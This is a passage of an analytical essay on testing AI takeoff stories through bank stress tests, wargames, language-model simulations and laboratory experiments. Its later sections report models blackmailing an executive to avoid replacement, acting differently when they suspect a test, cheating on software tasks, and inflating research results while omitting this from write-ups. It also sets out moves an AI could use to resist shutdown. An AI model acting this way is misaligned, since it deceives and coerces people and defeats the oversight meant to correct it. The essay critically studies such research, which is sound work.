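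Consumer spending makes up roughly two thirds of the US economy, so a 3.5 per cent fall in spending removes about 2.4 per cent of GDP before any further effects. For comparison, US output fell by 4 per cent in the 2008 crisis. But well-paid people often have savings, so a household whose income falls by 6 per cent may cut its spending by much less, at least for the first year.

For a bank, it also matters how the losses are distributed, because the same loss of income causes more defaults among households with less to spare. In a simple example, households have incomes 1.5 times their commitments, meaning their mortgage payments and essential costs. Income varies unpredictably by about 20 per cent, and a household defaults if its income falls below its commitments. About 2 per cent of these households default in a normal year. The figure rises to 7 per cent if everyone's income drops by 10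 per cent, to 18 per cent if it drops by 20 per cent, and to 40 per cent if it drops by 30 per cent.

Average income could also fall by 10 per cent because one household in ten loses all its income and the rest lose nothing. If none of the households that lose their income has savings or finds new work, about 12 per cent of all households default instead of 7. If a story gives only the average fall in income, the bank has to guess which case applies. The initial ratio of income to commitments matters even more. If income started at three times commitments, a 30 per cent drop for everybody would push only about one household in 10,000 into default.

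If a quarter of the invented bank's £150 billion of loans went to this kind of borrower, a 12 per cent default rate would mean £4.5 billion of defaulted loans. If the bank recovered 60 per cent of their value, it would lose £1.8 billion, which would lower its capital ratio by 1.8 percentage points. The bank could easily survive that, unless other parts of the essay's story, such as defaults by software companies, hit it at the same time.

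Supervisors can also run a reverse stress test, which starts with a bank in trouble and works back to what could have caused it. For losses on these loans alone to cut the invented bank's ratio from 14.5 to 8 per cent, the bank would have to lose £6.5 billion, which would require 43 per cent of the borrowers to default. Supervisors can then debate whether any believable version of the story leads to defaults on that scale.

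### The Bank of England's AI scenarios

According to Bloomberg Law, the Bank was considering in March 2026 whether to include an AI shock in its main bank stress tests, to capture a possible surge in defaults by households and companies. Such a test would be the closest official equivalent of the essay. The exercises the Bank has announced since cover other risks.

The first AI storyline came in June, in the Bank of England's *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026). Private markets are loans and investments that don't trade on public exchanges, including the loans behind many takeovers of software companies. Unlike an ordinary bank test, a system-wide exercise also examines how banks, funds and insurers react to one another. If they all try to sell at once to protect themselves, for example, they make one another's losses worse. *BOE unveils doomsday scenario for private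 markets stress test* (Business Times, 2026) reported that 46 firms had agreed to take part, with a final report due in 2027.

The scenario is another trade and energy shock. UK output falls by 4 per cent, unemployment peaks at 7.5 per cent and the Bank's interest rate reaches 7 per cent. AI does damage in two seemingly contradictory ways. Investors expect AI to disrupt software companies, so those companies lose value. Meanwhile, expensive energy and a hardware shortage slow the development of new AI models, and the hoped-for productivity gains arrive late. British technology companies lose a fifth of their revenue and half of their share value within two years.

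This is consistent, because share prices can fall over a threat that has not yet arrived. But it means the exercise tests only what the essay says about companies, not what it says about households. Heavily indebted software companies come under pressure in both stories, so the results may show how losses on their loans would spread. But in the Bank of England's scenario people lose their jobs because the economy is weak, whereas in the essay they lose them because AI is good at their work. The recovery is slow in the Bank's version partly because AI disappoints, with output still 2 per cent below its starting point after five years.

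A critical assumption is whether AI advances more slowly or more quickly than expected. Slower progress hurts the companies and lenders that have bet on AI, while faster progress might enrich those companies and ruin their customers' employees. A bank with large loans to datacentre builders and few mortgages could do badly in the first case and well in the second, so testing only one would give a misleading picture of which banks are safe.

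In July the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) announced a framework for monitoring how AI affects the economy and the financial system. Such a framework tracks what is happening and doesn't assume a disaster. Officials could use it to see when an AI scenario was becoming more relevant, but it can't replace running the scenario.

By October, AI turmoil was one option for the Bank of England's next system-wide exercise, though the Bank had not yet decided, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). The article lists three worries among officials, none of them mass unemployment: a bubble in AI shares, weaknesses in companies' cyber defences, and AI trading agents that make a shock worse by responding to it in the same way. The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, said of AI companies that "everybody's priced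 to be a winner". Like the worry about a bubble, this is a concern that AI will earn less than investors expect.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) of 26 November describes the financing of AI as increasingly complex, circular and opaque, which makes trouble more likely to spread. It also says that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control AI agents, both individually and in groups. According to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026), the Bank will include threats from advanced AI in its 2027 test of operational resilience. That test covers whether financial firms can keep their services running during a serious cyber incident, so a bank could pass it while holding far too many mortgages from borrowers who are about to lose their jobs to AI.

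## Playing the story as a wargame

In a wargame, players take the roles of people in the story and choose what to do. This is useful when the outcome depends on how people react to one another, because a calculation like a bank stress test is not enough. For example, a president might seize an AI company while Chinese leaders decide whether to attack its datacentres. AI companies have started to use wargames too. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster*, reported that OpenAI was rehearsing for a public revolt after an AI catastrophe.

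Three series of games show how much the format varies. The AI Futures Project's exercise continues the plot of *AI 2027* and has been run more than 30 times, according to the project's *About Us* page. RAND's "Day After" games put players on a US cabinet committee during an AI crisis, and there have been hundreds of them, according to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*. Intelligence Rising is a game about the race to build advanced AI, designed mainly for teaching. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew lessons from 43 games that three of them had led between September 2020 and July 2024.

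| | AI Futures Project | RAND's "Robot Insurgency" | Intelligence Rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 4 hours | 2 hours | 4–5 hours |
| Usual number of players | 8–14 | 10–16 | 8–12 |
| Time covered | About a month per turn | Two turns, a week apart | Two years per turn |
| Who controls China | A player | The script | A team |
| Who controls the AI | A player | The script | Nobody; dice decide whether it is safe |

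### What the designers decide before anyone plays

The AI Futures Project starts its wargame in April 2027 because it regards this as the last point in the story that is close to a robust prediction. By then, an American company has just built a superhuman coder, and China has stolen a copy. Players therefore can't prevent the theft, and they have no time to develop the technology for verifying a treaty, which had to be ready well in advance in the group's own *AI 2040*. Most games end with superintelligence, but this is little evidence about whether acting in 2025 could have avoided it. A later session, *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, hosted by a Montréal AI safety group, moves the starting date nine months to January 2028, but players still take over just before progress accelerates.

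An actor without a player can only do what the script or the facilitator allows. Nobody plays China in RAND's games, so the committee can debate whether Beijing would cooperate, but no player pursuing China's interests can respond. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown*, an exercise about a crisis over Chinese AGI, participants played China as well as American agencies.

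In Intelligence Rising, nobody plays the AI. When a team builds the most advanced kind, a dice roll decides whether it is safe, so the AI can't deceive its developers over several turns as Agent-4 does. In the AI Futures Project's wargame, a player controls the AI and draws its goals from a distribution that includes aligned goals, misaligned goals and mixtures of the two. The odds of this draw affect how the games end. Suppose a misaligned AI took over in half of its games and an aligned AI never did. The AI would take over in a quarter of all games if half the draws were misaligned, and in half of all games if every draw were, even with human players who were equally good at stopping it. Readers therefore need to know the odds to interpret a count of takeovers.

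Designers also influence what the players want. A team wins Intelligence Rising by safely building advanced AI, or by getting far enough ahead in money or in one kind of power and staying there for a full turn. Everyone loses if global stability reaches zero or a team builds advanced AI without enough safety work. No team wins just by preventing advanced AI from being built, so the races that usually develop are partly a result of the rules. The AI Futures Project instead asks most players to act as they think their real counterparts would. This removes the artificial incentive, but makes the result depend more on how well the players understand those people.

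In Intelligence Rising, teams choose their moves at the same time and can hide them from one another, which makes deception possible. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that deception is common and that teams often break agreements to slow down. But after a treaty, the facilitator may ask each party in private whether it will comply or cheat, and this question could give players the idea of cheating. Usually at least one party cheats, but this can happen even when each party is likely to comply. If four parties each independently complied 80 per cent of the time, the chance of at least one cheating would be 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59 per cent.

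The length of a turn limits which responses can work. In RAND's "Robot Insurgency", a week passes between the two turns, which is long enough for players to disconnect systems and contact Beijing but too short to pass a law or build a backup power grid. A turn of Intelligence Rising covers two years, and each team gets only two policy actions per turn. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that governments in the game were slow and mostly reacted to problems that had already appeared, but the limit on actions would make any government look slow. The designers also set up the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act early.

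Scripted events can make a policy fail whatever the players do. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes how RAND ran the same crisis with 15 to 20 senior officials each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model backed by the players' own government, for cyberattacks. The officials had some leverage over the developer in the first turn, but lost it in the second, when the script introduced an equally capable model that anyone could download.

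Adjudication means deciding the results of the players' moves. In Intelligence Rising, a facilitator does this using judgement, dice and scores for each team's budget and its military, cyber and "soft" power. Facilitators differed in how they decided some important outcomes, including whether a company was nationalised and whether an advanced AI system was safe. They also report that China can nationalise its AI companies fully while the United States usually can't. But when an American team tried, the facilitator could make it pass extra tests that represented opposition in Congress or the courts. It is reasonable to assume such opposition, but the games can't confirm it because the facilitators added it themselves.

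An AI game master adjudicates *Contrary Research Retreat*, a game set in the world of *AI 2027*. *Position* (Matlin, 2026) lists opaque adjudication among the dangers of using language models this way.

The debriefing determines what counts as a finding. RAND's notetakers listen for issues the players had to judge, capabilities they wanted and plans they lacked. For a biological scenario, for example, *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) lists better biological surveillance and more intelligence work among the capabilities to develop. A group that thought the government already had what it needed would give the notetakers little to record. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising filled in a form after only 17 of the 43 games, so much of the evidence comes from their memory.

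### What RAND's cabinet games found

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of "Robot Insurgency". In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, have spread around the world and are taking over factories. In both turns, the players act as a committee that must advise the president on how to respond.

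Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, seven of them senior enough to count as "principals", and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The fourth group consisted entirely of officials, while nine of the twelve people in the third were junior analysts. An issue that comes up in such different groups probably does not depend much on who was playing.

All four groups tried to work out who had launched the attack, which was almost guaranteed because the scenario withheld the answer and invited players to discuss it. Their reasons for needing the answer are more informative. They were choosing between two responses that the United States could hardly carry out at once. If China was responsible, players considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent a Chinese move elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted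 to work quickly with China to lock down networks.

The players therefore looked for measures that would make sense whoever was to blame, such as protecting critical infrastructure, isolating datacentres that might be compromised and preparing to disable dangerous robots. They also wanted to shut down particular systems, but doubted that the government knew which ones were vulnerable or could get the owners to act in time. As a stress test, the exercise exposes a weakness in any plan that waits to identify a culprit before responding. It can't show whether isolating the datacentres would have stopped the AI agents, because the next event was already scripted.

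*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of the game "Two Moonshots". Players first heard that China would spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced that it had crossed a threshold it regarded as AGI, and asked for government support. Players had to decide whether to believe either claim. They often suggested speeding up American companies with more investment, looser energy regulation and access to government data.

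The players' recommendations varied with what they already believed. Those who worried more about falling behind China wanted to accelerate American AI or obstruct China's. Those who worried more about AI safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. Players who expected the first country with AGI to gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive action, even if it meant bypassing normal government procedures. The advice from one game may therefore mostly reflect who took part. The list of disagreements is more useful, because it gives analysts questions, such as whether a first-mover advantage would last, to study before a real committee has to decide in an afternoon.

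*Infinite Potential* (Sytsma, 2026) covers the largest published set of RAND's games, 26 games about the economy played between April 2025 and May 2026 by people from government, business and civil society. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers very quickly and overwhelm existing safety nets. But the scenarios assumed that AI would cause severe economic disruption, so the players' repeated warnings are not independent evidence that it will.

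The games are better evidence about preparedness. Their main conclusion is that the disruption could outpace every tool the government now has. People who have worked with these tools may be good judges of that, though none of them had to calculate it. Someone could check part of the conclusion by comparing the scenario's monthly job losses with the number of claims unemployment offices can process in a month.

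Girven, a co-author of the synthesis, writes that RAND's games are meant for preparedness, not prediction, but also describes them as a growing empirical base for understanding the human side of AGI policy. The second description is fair if the evidence concerns how participants reason under pressure. Running more games would not provide evidence about how often AI agents escape.

### Four years of Intelligence Rising

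Intelligence Rising has a longer record and more explicit rules than the other games. Much of the early work took place at CSER, a Cambridge centre, whose *Intelligence Rising* page says researchers designed the game to let decision-makers stress-test their assumptions. It usually has four teams, which play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. The teams take policy actions and divide their research effort between making AI more capable and making it safer.

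The most worrying pattern appears when one side is about to win. Companies tell governments that safety is important, then neglect it themselves as they approach the most advanced AI. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from deploying it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues explain that players feared permanent domination by the winner, and suggest that a prior agreement protecting each side's autonomy could reduce the danger. The mechanism is plausible even without the game, because a country that expects to lose everything soon has little reason to hold back. The game also showed that groups of players repeatedly reached this position without a script.

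No team that had built the most advanced AI delayed deploying it over safety concerns, although the facilitator almost always offered that option. This is limited evidence of recklessness because teams often reached this point on the final turn. A real company could use a six-month delay to test its AI, but a team that waited on the final turn would have no turns left for testing. Players sometimes agreed to pause before building such a system, and those games often went better.

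Some findings depend on how the players imagine other people. Teams playing China tended to take AI safety seriously, and the three facilitators became more willing to accept a Chinese victory in the race if an agreement protected Western countries. But most players were from Europe and North America and felt less comfortable playing Chinese leaders than Western ones. Their play therefore reflected a Western idea of Chinese policy and is not a reason to feel reassured about the actual Chinese government.

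The same problem affects the game's treatment of American politics. Gruetzemacher told Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* that the results are very sensitive to changes of power in the United States. In the 43 games, a change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually damaged trust and agreements. The game has an election every two turns, which the facilitator decides using dice and conditions such as unemployment. The players then choose how the new president behaves, and they varied a lot in how they played Republicans. Even American players found it hard to switch parties. The games therefore better support the finding that a transfer of power can disrupt a treaty than the finding about which party would do it.

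The designers made AI progress in the game faster than they expected real progress to be, to surprise players and keep the political situation familiar. They later found that the faster pace had matched events better than their own expectations. This match was a good reason to keep the technology rules, but it doesn't make the players' decisions more realistic.

### Variants as crude experiments

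The AI Futures Project reports that its games always include cyberattacks, that China sometimes invades Taiwan, and that a few games escalate to a world war. The organisers can change part of the setup to learn why games end differently.

In a game similar to *AI 2040: Plan A*, the American government was more competent and more alarmed about AI than the designers expect it to be. It led an international agreement to pause, and the humans won easily. The AIs easily won a variant called "Optimal China", in which China was the competent and alarmed government and considered both human extinction and American dominance unacceptable.

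Someone who played in both games attributed the reversal to bargaining power. The United States has more computing power and influence. If it proposes a pause, China's alternative is probably to lose the race, so China will accept almost any deal that gives it a share of the benefits. If China proposes the pause, it has little to offer an American government that expects to win and doesn't fear a takeover. In the game, China could not even win over economic partners such as Brazil, which were afraid to oppose the United States.

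This explanation is plausible, but other things also differed. Each variant made one government more competent than in the standard game, so the two variants differed in both governments. A proper comparison would also need a game in which both are alarmed and one in which neither is. The AI's goals came from a random draw. In "Optimal China", the AI wanted power within some ethical limits, and the companies' safety tests failed to detect this. Kokotajlo thought China could have played more aggressively, though it had only about nine months before superintelligence.

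Luck alone could explain a reversal between two single games. If the change in the setup made no difference and exactly one of the two games was going to end well, there would be a 1 in 2 chance that it was the "Plan A" game. With three games of each kind and three good endings among the six, the chance that all three fall under "Plan A" is 1 in 20. With four of each and four good endings, it is 1 in 70. Running three of each would take 24 hours of play and 48 to 84 places for players, which is feasible for a group that has already run more than 30 games.

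One game per condition can still show that an outcome is possible under the rules and suggest why it happened. An analyst may be able to check that explanation without running another game, for example by asking how much computing power China would need before an American government had to take its proposal seriously.

Animal welfare advocates changed the story rather than one actor. For Sentient Futures' *AGI × Animals Wargame*, the organisers first ran the AI Futures exercise unaltered, then wrote their own scenario and tried it at a conference. In September 2025, 19 leaders of the animal movement played a revised version in Warsaw, in four rounds over three hours. The scenario began in January 2029, as China was introducing an AI system for farming caged chickens at home and in parts of Africa. American companies developed AGI after the second round.

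The advocates' usual methods worked badly. A campaign against the Chinese system failed because the chicken was cheap and plentiful. Vegan employees at an AI company went on strike over the use of its technology in animal farming, which worked until AGI made them replaceable and the government ordered the company to fire them. This result is useful to anyone who hopes that employees will restrain AI companies, since their bargaining power may disappear just when AI becomes most dangerous. The failure of slower campaigns is weaker evidence, because the game lasted only three hours and four rounds, which gave them little time to work.

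Every version of the animal game ended with the United States and China close to war. This doesn't show that the ending is robust, because it could come from what the designers kept. The story was completely new, but they retained the rivalry, the arrival of AGI and much of the format. They also acknowledged help from Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project, and wrote that next time they would make players spend more of their actions on animals and fewer on the AI race.

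### Games that feed the story that feeds the games

The AI Futures Project's early exercises, with hundreds of participants, informed *AI 2027*. Later exercises started from the published story, and other groups borrowed from it too. The background to *Contrary Research Retreat*, for instance, includes China's theft of an AI model in early 2027. If players in these games end up with a close race between the United States and China, that isn't independent support for the story, because the games began with a close race taken from it.

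Moving back and forth in this way makes sense because players who each pursue one actor's interests guard against the convenient endings that a single author can write in scenario scrutiny. Players also notice consequences that an author could miss, which the author can add to the next draft.

In "Optimal China", for example, missile strikes destroyed many datacentres during the game, which made Taiwan, the main source of new AI chips, more important. Suppose the world's existing chips equal 20 months of Taiwan's production. One more month then adds 5 per cent. If strikes destroy three quarters of the chips, the same month of production adds 20 per cent, so whoever controls the factories can catch up much faster. Anyone can check this argument, so it is valid even if the players were all friends of the author.

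Counting outcomes, by contrast, depends on the games being independent. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising acknowledge that they designed the game, ran it, learned from one another's sessions and then wrote up the results. The players' outlooks also overlapped. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked on AI or were training to, and all five conference games took place at events of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI.

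A standard formula shows how much this could matter. If the results of any two games have a correlation of ρ, then n games contain about as much information about the average result as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent games. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 43 games are worth about eight. However many more games the same people ran, the total would never exceed ten. Nobody has measured the correlation, but the formula explains why a few games by a new team could be worth more than another 40 by the old one.

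The 43 games of Intelligence Rising finished before *AI 2027* appeared, and theft of AI secrets was one of the most common events in them, as it is in the story. This agreement is somewhat better evidence than a theft in one of the AI Futures Project's own games, but it is still limited because cyber power is one of the few resources that teams in Intelligence Rising can use against each other. RAND's games aren't completely separate from the story either, since Matt Chessen is named both on the "Two Moonshots" report and among the people the AI Futures Project thanks for reviewing *AI 2027*.

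Players can miss an important move even over many games. After *AI 2027* came out, a reader asked why Agent-4, which ran OpenBrain's cybersecurity, let the company shut it down in the slowdown ending. It could have planted a backdoor in the network, let a competitor steal its weights while appearing to defend them, or leaked damaging information about the people who wanted to stop it. One of the story's authors called this the best objection so far and replied that none of it had happened in their wargames, perhaps because the players lacked imagination. A human who plays a superhuman AI can only make moves that a human would think of, so a plan that defeats the AI in every game has been tested only against human strategies.

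## Simulating the story with AI models in the laboratory

A human wargame takes an afternoon and about a dozen people. If language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play all the parts, the same game can take minutes, and an organiser can repeat it hundreds of times. Researchers also study the models themselves, either by putting one in a fictional situation like those in *AI 2027* and recording what it does, or by testing a single step in the story, such as whether AI can do AI research.

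A model that plays the president is useful only if its choices resemble a president's. When a model plays an AI about to be shut off, the experimenter instead needs grounds for thinking that the model would behave the same way outside the experiment.

### Language models as players

Hogan and Brennen (2024), in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, describe Snow Globe, a free program that runs such games. It works in a loop:

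1. The program keeps a written history of the game. If some events are secret, each player gets an incomplete version.
2. Each player, a language model with a short description of its role, receives the history and answers the question of what it does next.
3. Another model, acting as moderator, combines the players' plans into an account of what happens.
4. The program adds this account to the history, and the next turn begins.

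The moderator is a language model that fills the role of the human facilitator in Intelligence Rising. When Hogan and Brennen added the sentence "Include unexpected consequences" to its prompt, it invented events that no player had planned, such as riots. It also sometimes made up plans for the players. In a takeoff game, the model's guess would decide whether a company's security stops a theft, so someone has to read the transcripts.

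As a demonstration, Hogan and Brennen had AI models play the leaders of two fictional countries in a dispute over a province. War broke out in 1 of 20 games between two "doves", 4 of 20 between a dove and a "hawk", and 14 of 20 between two hawks. Hogan and Brennen warn against trusting the raw percentages. Even the increase in wars with more hawks is modest evidence, because the hawks were instructed to pursue their goal even if it meant starting a war.

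The fullest comparison with human experts also dates from 2024 and used models that are now long out of date. In *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), 107 national-security experts in 21 teams advised an American president during a simulated crisis near the Taiwan Strait. They first set rules for a new AI-enabled weapon, then decided how to respond after it killed members of China's maritime militia. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 received the same briefing and simulated whole teams, in sets of 80 games.

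For 13 of the 21 possible actions, the researchers found no statistically significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the experts chose them. For GPT-4, this was true of 8 actions. The comparison could have missed fairly large differences because it included only 21 human teams. If half of those teams chose an action, the margin of error on that share is about 21 percentage points either way.

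The simulated discussions were much less lifelike. Players made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the prompt told them to argue, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. A simulation of the OpenBrain committee, which splits 6–4 over Agent-4, would be of little interest if the members all agreed.

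Hogan and Brennen point out that their own personas did change the outcome. The two results are compatible, because a persona that states a goal ("avoid war at all costs") nearly tells the model what to do, while one that describes a personality leaves the model to work out how such a person would act. Takeoff games need personas of the second kind, which are harder for the model to play, because nobody knows exactly what a real president would want.

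### Hawks in one game, bureaucrats in another

Newer models play longer and more complicated games. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action. The signal and action could differ, so models could bluff. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and told only that model.

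At least one side made nuclear threats or preparations in every game. Each model appeared 14 times, counting a game against a copy of itself as two appearances. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 12 of its appearances, Gemini in 11 and GPT-5.2 in 9. A model reached all-out nuclear war three times, but in two of those cases GPT-5.2 had made an already extreme choice and an accident raised it to the maximum. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

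In games against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. It used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one. Payne acknowledges that only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the difference.

Takeoff stories contain many deadlines. The organiser of a game based on *AI 2027* could tell the models that DeepCent will catch up in two months, or only that it is close behind. This choice might affect the result more than the policy being tested, so the organiser should run both versions. Models that never concede anything would also be a poor test of a treaty, because the treaty might fail in every run whatever its terms.

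*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026), written for George Mason University's National Security Institute, describes a game that had the opposite problem. In November 2025, 15 defence attachés and senior military representatives from 12 NATO countries played the alliance, and ChatGPT 4.0 played Russia. The crisis began when Russia anchored a drilling platform in Norway's exclusive economic zone near Svalbard, and it lasted five turns.

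The AI gave the players some hard choices. When Norway tried to inspect the platform, the AI blocked the approach with armed coastguard vessels, banned exports of Arctic oil, protested at the United Nations and staged media footage. Some players then wanted to keep up the pressure, while others feared losing the public argument. But the attachés and four outside experts on Russia found the AI too rational. It never made a direct nuclear threat or acted out of anger, and it escalated in small, predictable steps. It also offered Poland better terms on gas shipments, although Russia does not ship gas to Poland.

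Wolfe attributes this caution partly to the prompt, which penalised escalation and described Russia's institutions but not Putin's personality. If a model played China in one of RAND's "Day After" games, players would finally face an opponent that responds to them, but whoever wrote the prompt would have chosen much of its character.

Payne's models routinely used nuclear threats, while Wolfe's made no direct ones. The models, crises and instructions all differed, so nobody can say how much each mattered. The contrast is still a good reason to distrust any general claim that language models are warlike or cautious.

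### Does the player understand the game?

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) uses a much simpler game about a race to develop AI. In each round, two companies each choose between safe development, which moves a company forward by 1, and unsafe development, which moves it forward by 1.5 and earns more points. The race lasts at least five rounds and nine on average, and the company in front at the end wins a 100-point prize. The winner, but not the loser, may then suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback is a maximum risk, fixed for each race, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner chose unsafe development.

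The table shows a company's expected points under these rules in a race of exactly nine rounds, with each company making the same choice every round.

| Maximum risk | Safe, rival safe | Unsafe, rival safe | Safe, rival unsafe | Unsafe, rival unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

At 10 per cent, a company does better by developing unsafely, whatever its rival does. At 60 per cent, a company does best by matching its rival. At 90 per cent, two safe companies do far better than two unsafe ones, but a company with an unsafe rival still gains very slightly by being unsafe too.

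A model that chooses safe development at 10 per cent may be cautious or may have miscalculated. Pham and colleagues therefore tested the models' understanding before interpreting their choices. They found that a model could recite the rules well and still lose track of the state of the race or miscalculate the expected points. Giving models the correct arithmetic could change their later choices, even though the rules stayed the same. Among the seven models tested, those with similar overall rates of unsafe play also differed in how they reacted to a rival's moves and to falling behind.

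This is a reason for caution about reports that AI models "chose to race" in some percentage of takeoff games. A model that can lose track of a game with two options may also lose track of who has which weights, chips and treaties after ten turns of a story. Keeping score in ordinary software, as Pham and colleagues did, prevents some of these mistakes.

### What a thousand runs can add

Language models are useful as players mainly because their games are easy to repeat. *"Day After"* games and the AI Futures Project's exercises need people's time, whereas with language models researchers can change one condition, run 500 games and compare them with 500 unchanged ones. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) uses this approach to study how conditions such as communication between players affect a repeated security game, and records the models' private reasoning as well as their public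 messages. It presents the method as an addition to history, theory and experiments with people.

Running a simulation more times reduces random error but not bias. Suppose a model starts a war in 70 per cent of runs of some crisis, while real leaders would do so in 30 per cent. Increasing the number of runs from 20 to 1,000 shrinks the margin of error from about 20 points to about 3, but the estimate is still about 40 points too high.

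Comparing two conditions can cancel some of a model's bias toward war if the bias is equally strong in both. But the bias may depend on the condition, for example if the model overreacts to deadlines. Using several models helps only to the extent that their biases differ, and their biases may be similar because developers train them on much of the same text. A move that doesn't appear in the training text may be missing from every run, just as human players may all overlook the same plan for Agent-4.

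Organisers can check a result by changing details that shouldn't affect it. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) repeats its questions with the answers in random order and adds framing sentences to otherwise identical scenarios. If such changes affect a takeoff game's result as much as the policy does, the organiser can't draw a conclusion about the policy. If they don't, the result is a good reason to try the same comparison with human players, who are too expensive to use for every idea.

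### Putting a model in Agent-4's position

In *AI 2027*, the committee considers shutting off an AI that has its own goals. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025) put 16 real models in a similar position. In the best-known version, a model was given a goal and access to a fictional company's email. It learned from the emails that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent.

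Treated as a stress test, this experiment counts against any plan that relies on ordinary safety training to stop a model from harming people when it faces replacement. The models came from several companies, so a flaw peculiar to one developer is unlikely to explain the result. The experiment doesn't show that the models had a lasting wish to survive, of the kind Agent-4 might have, because a model could produce the same emails by working out what the character in such a story would do next.

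The percentages are not rates of blackmail in ordinary use. That rate has two parts:

rate in use = how often such a situation arises × how often the model misbehaves in it

If companies gave a model 100 million tasks a day and one in a million created this dilemma, a 96 per cent rate would mean 96 attempts a day. If one in a billion did, there would be about one attempt every ten days. The experiment did not measure how often the dilemma arises. The 96 per cent rate also came from unusual conditions, because Lynch and colleagues deliberately left the model few other ways to protect its goal. In a real employee's inbox, the model would find more distractions and more people to appeal to.

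A model may also suspect that the situation is a test. When Lynch and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was being tested, it attempted blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5 per cent of those where it concluded that it was a test. Some of the difference could arise because a model already inclined to blackmail was more likely to conclude that the situation was real. But the gap is large enough to make comparisons between models difficult.

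Suppose those two rates stay fixed while later models get better at recognising tests. A model that recognises 10 per cent of tests attempts blackmail in about 50 per cent of all runs, and one that recognises 90 per cent does so in about 11 per cent. A developer could report a great improvement in safety even though the later model is just as likely to attempt blackmail when it believes the situation is real. Anyone who uses such a rate in a takeoff exercise therefore needs to know how often the model recognised the test. The title of *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) suggests that the problem extends to wargames.

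Tests built from real work need less fictional detail. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had tested on software tasks before release, cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task the model found hidden source code containing the expected answer, and in others it submitted work meant to reveal a hidden set of tests. METR cautions that the wording of its prompts can affect such rates too.

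This cheating matters to takeoff models as well as to safety. The AI Futures Project extrapolates time horizons measured on METR's tasks, and METR found that Sol's result depended heavily on how the attempts to cheat were scored. Counting a cheated task as a success makes the AI model look closer to automating research than it is, while counting it as a failure may hide an ability to do the task honestly.

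### Can AI do the research?

Every fast takeoff story needs AI to take over AI research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of this by the research group Epoch AI. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had to invent a new way of improving a language model after its main training. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on graphics chips and no internet access. The researchers compared the results with SDPO, a recently published method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen it.

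Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain over the earlier baseline. But it made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15 per cent when the researchers compared results after similar amounts of training time. Even this small gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models also exaggerated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and both acknowledged in their notes that this would inflate the result. Sol's write-up did not mention the repeated runs. In *AI 2027*, Agent-3 uses similar statistical tricks to make weak results look exciting.

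Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set a broader task in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an AI agent based on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and extra money for computing. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results as they would submissions to a leading conference.

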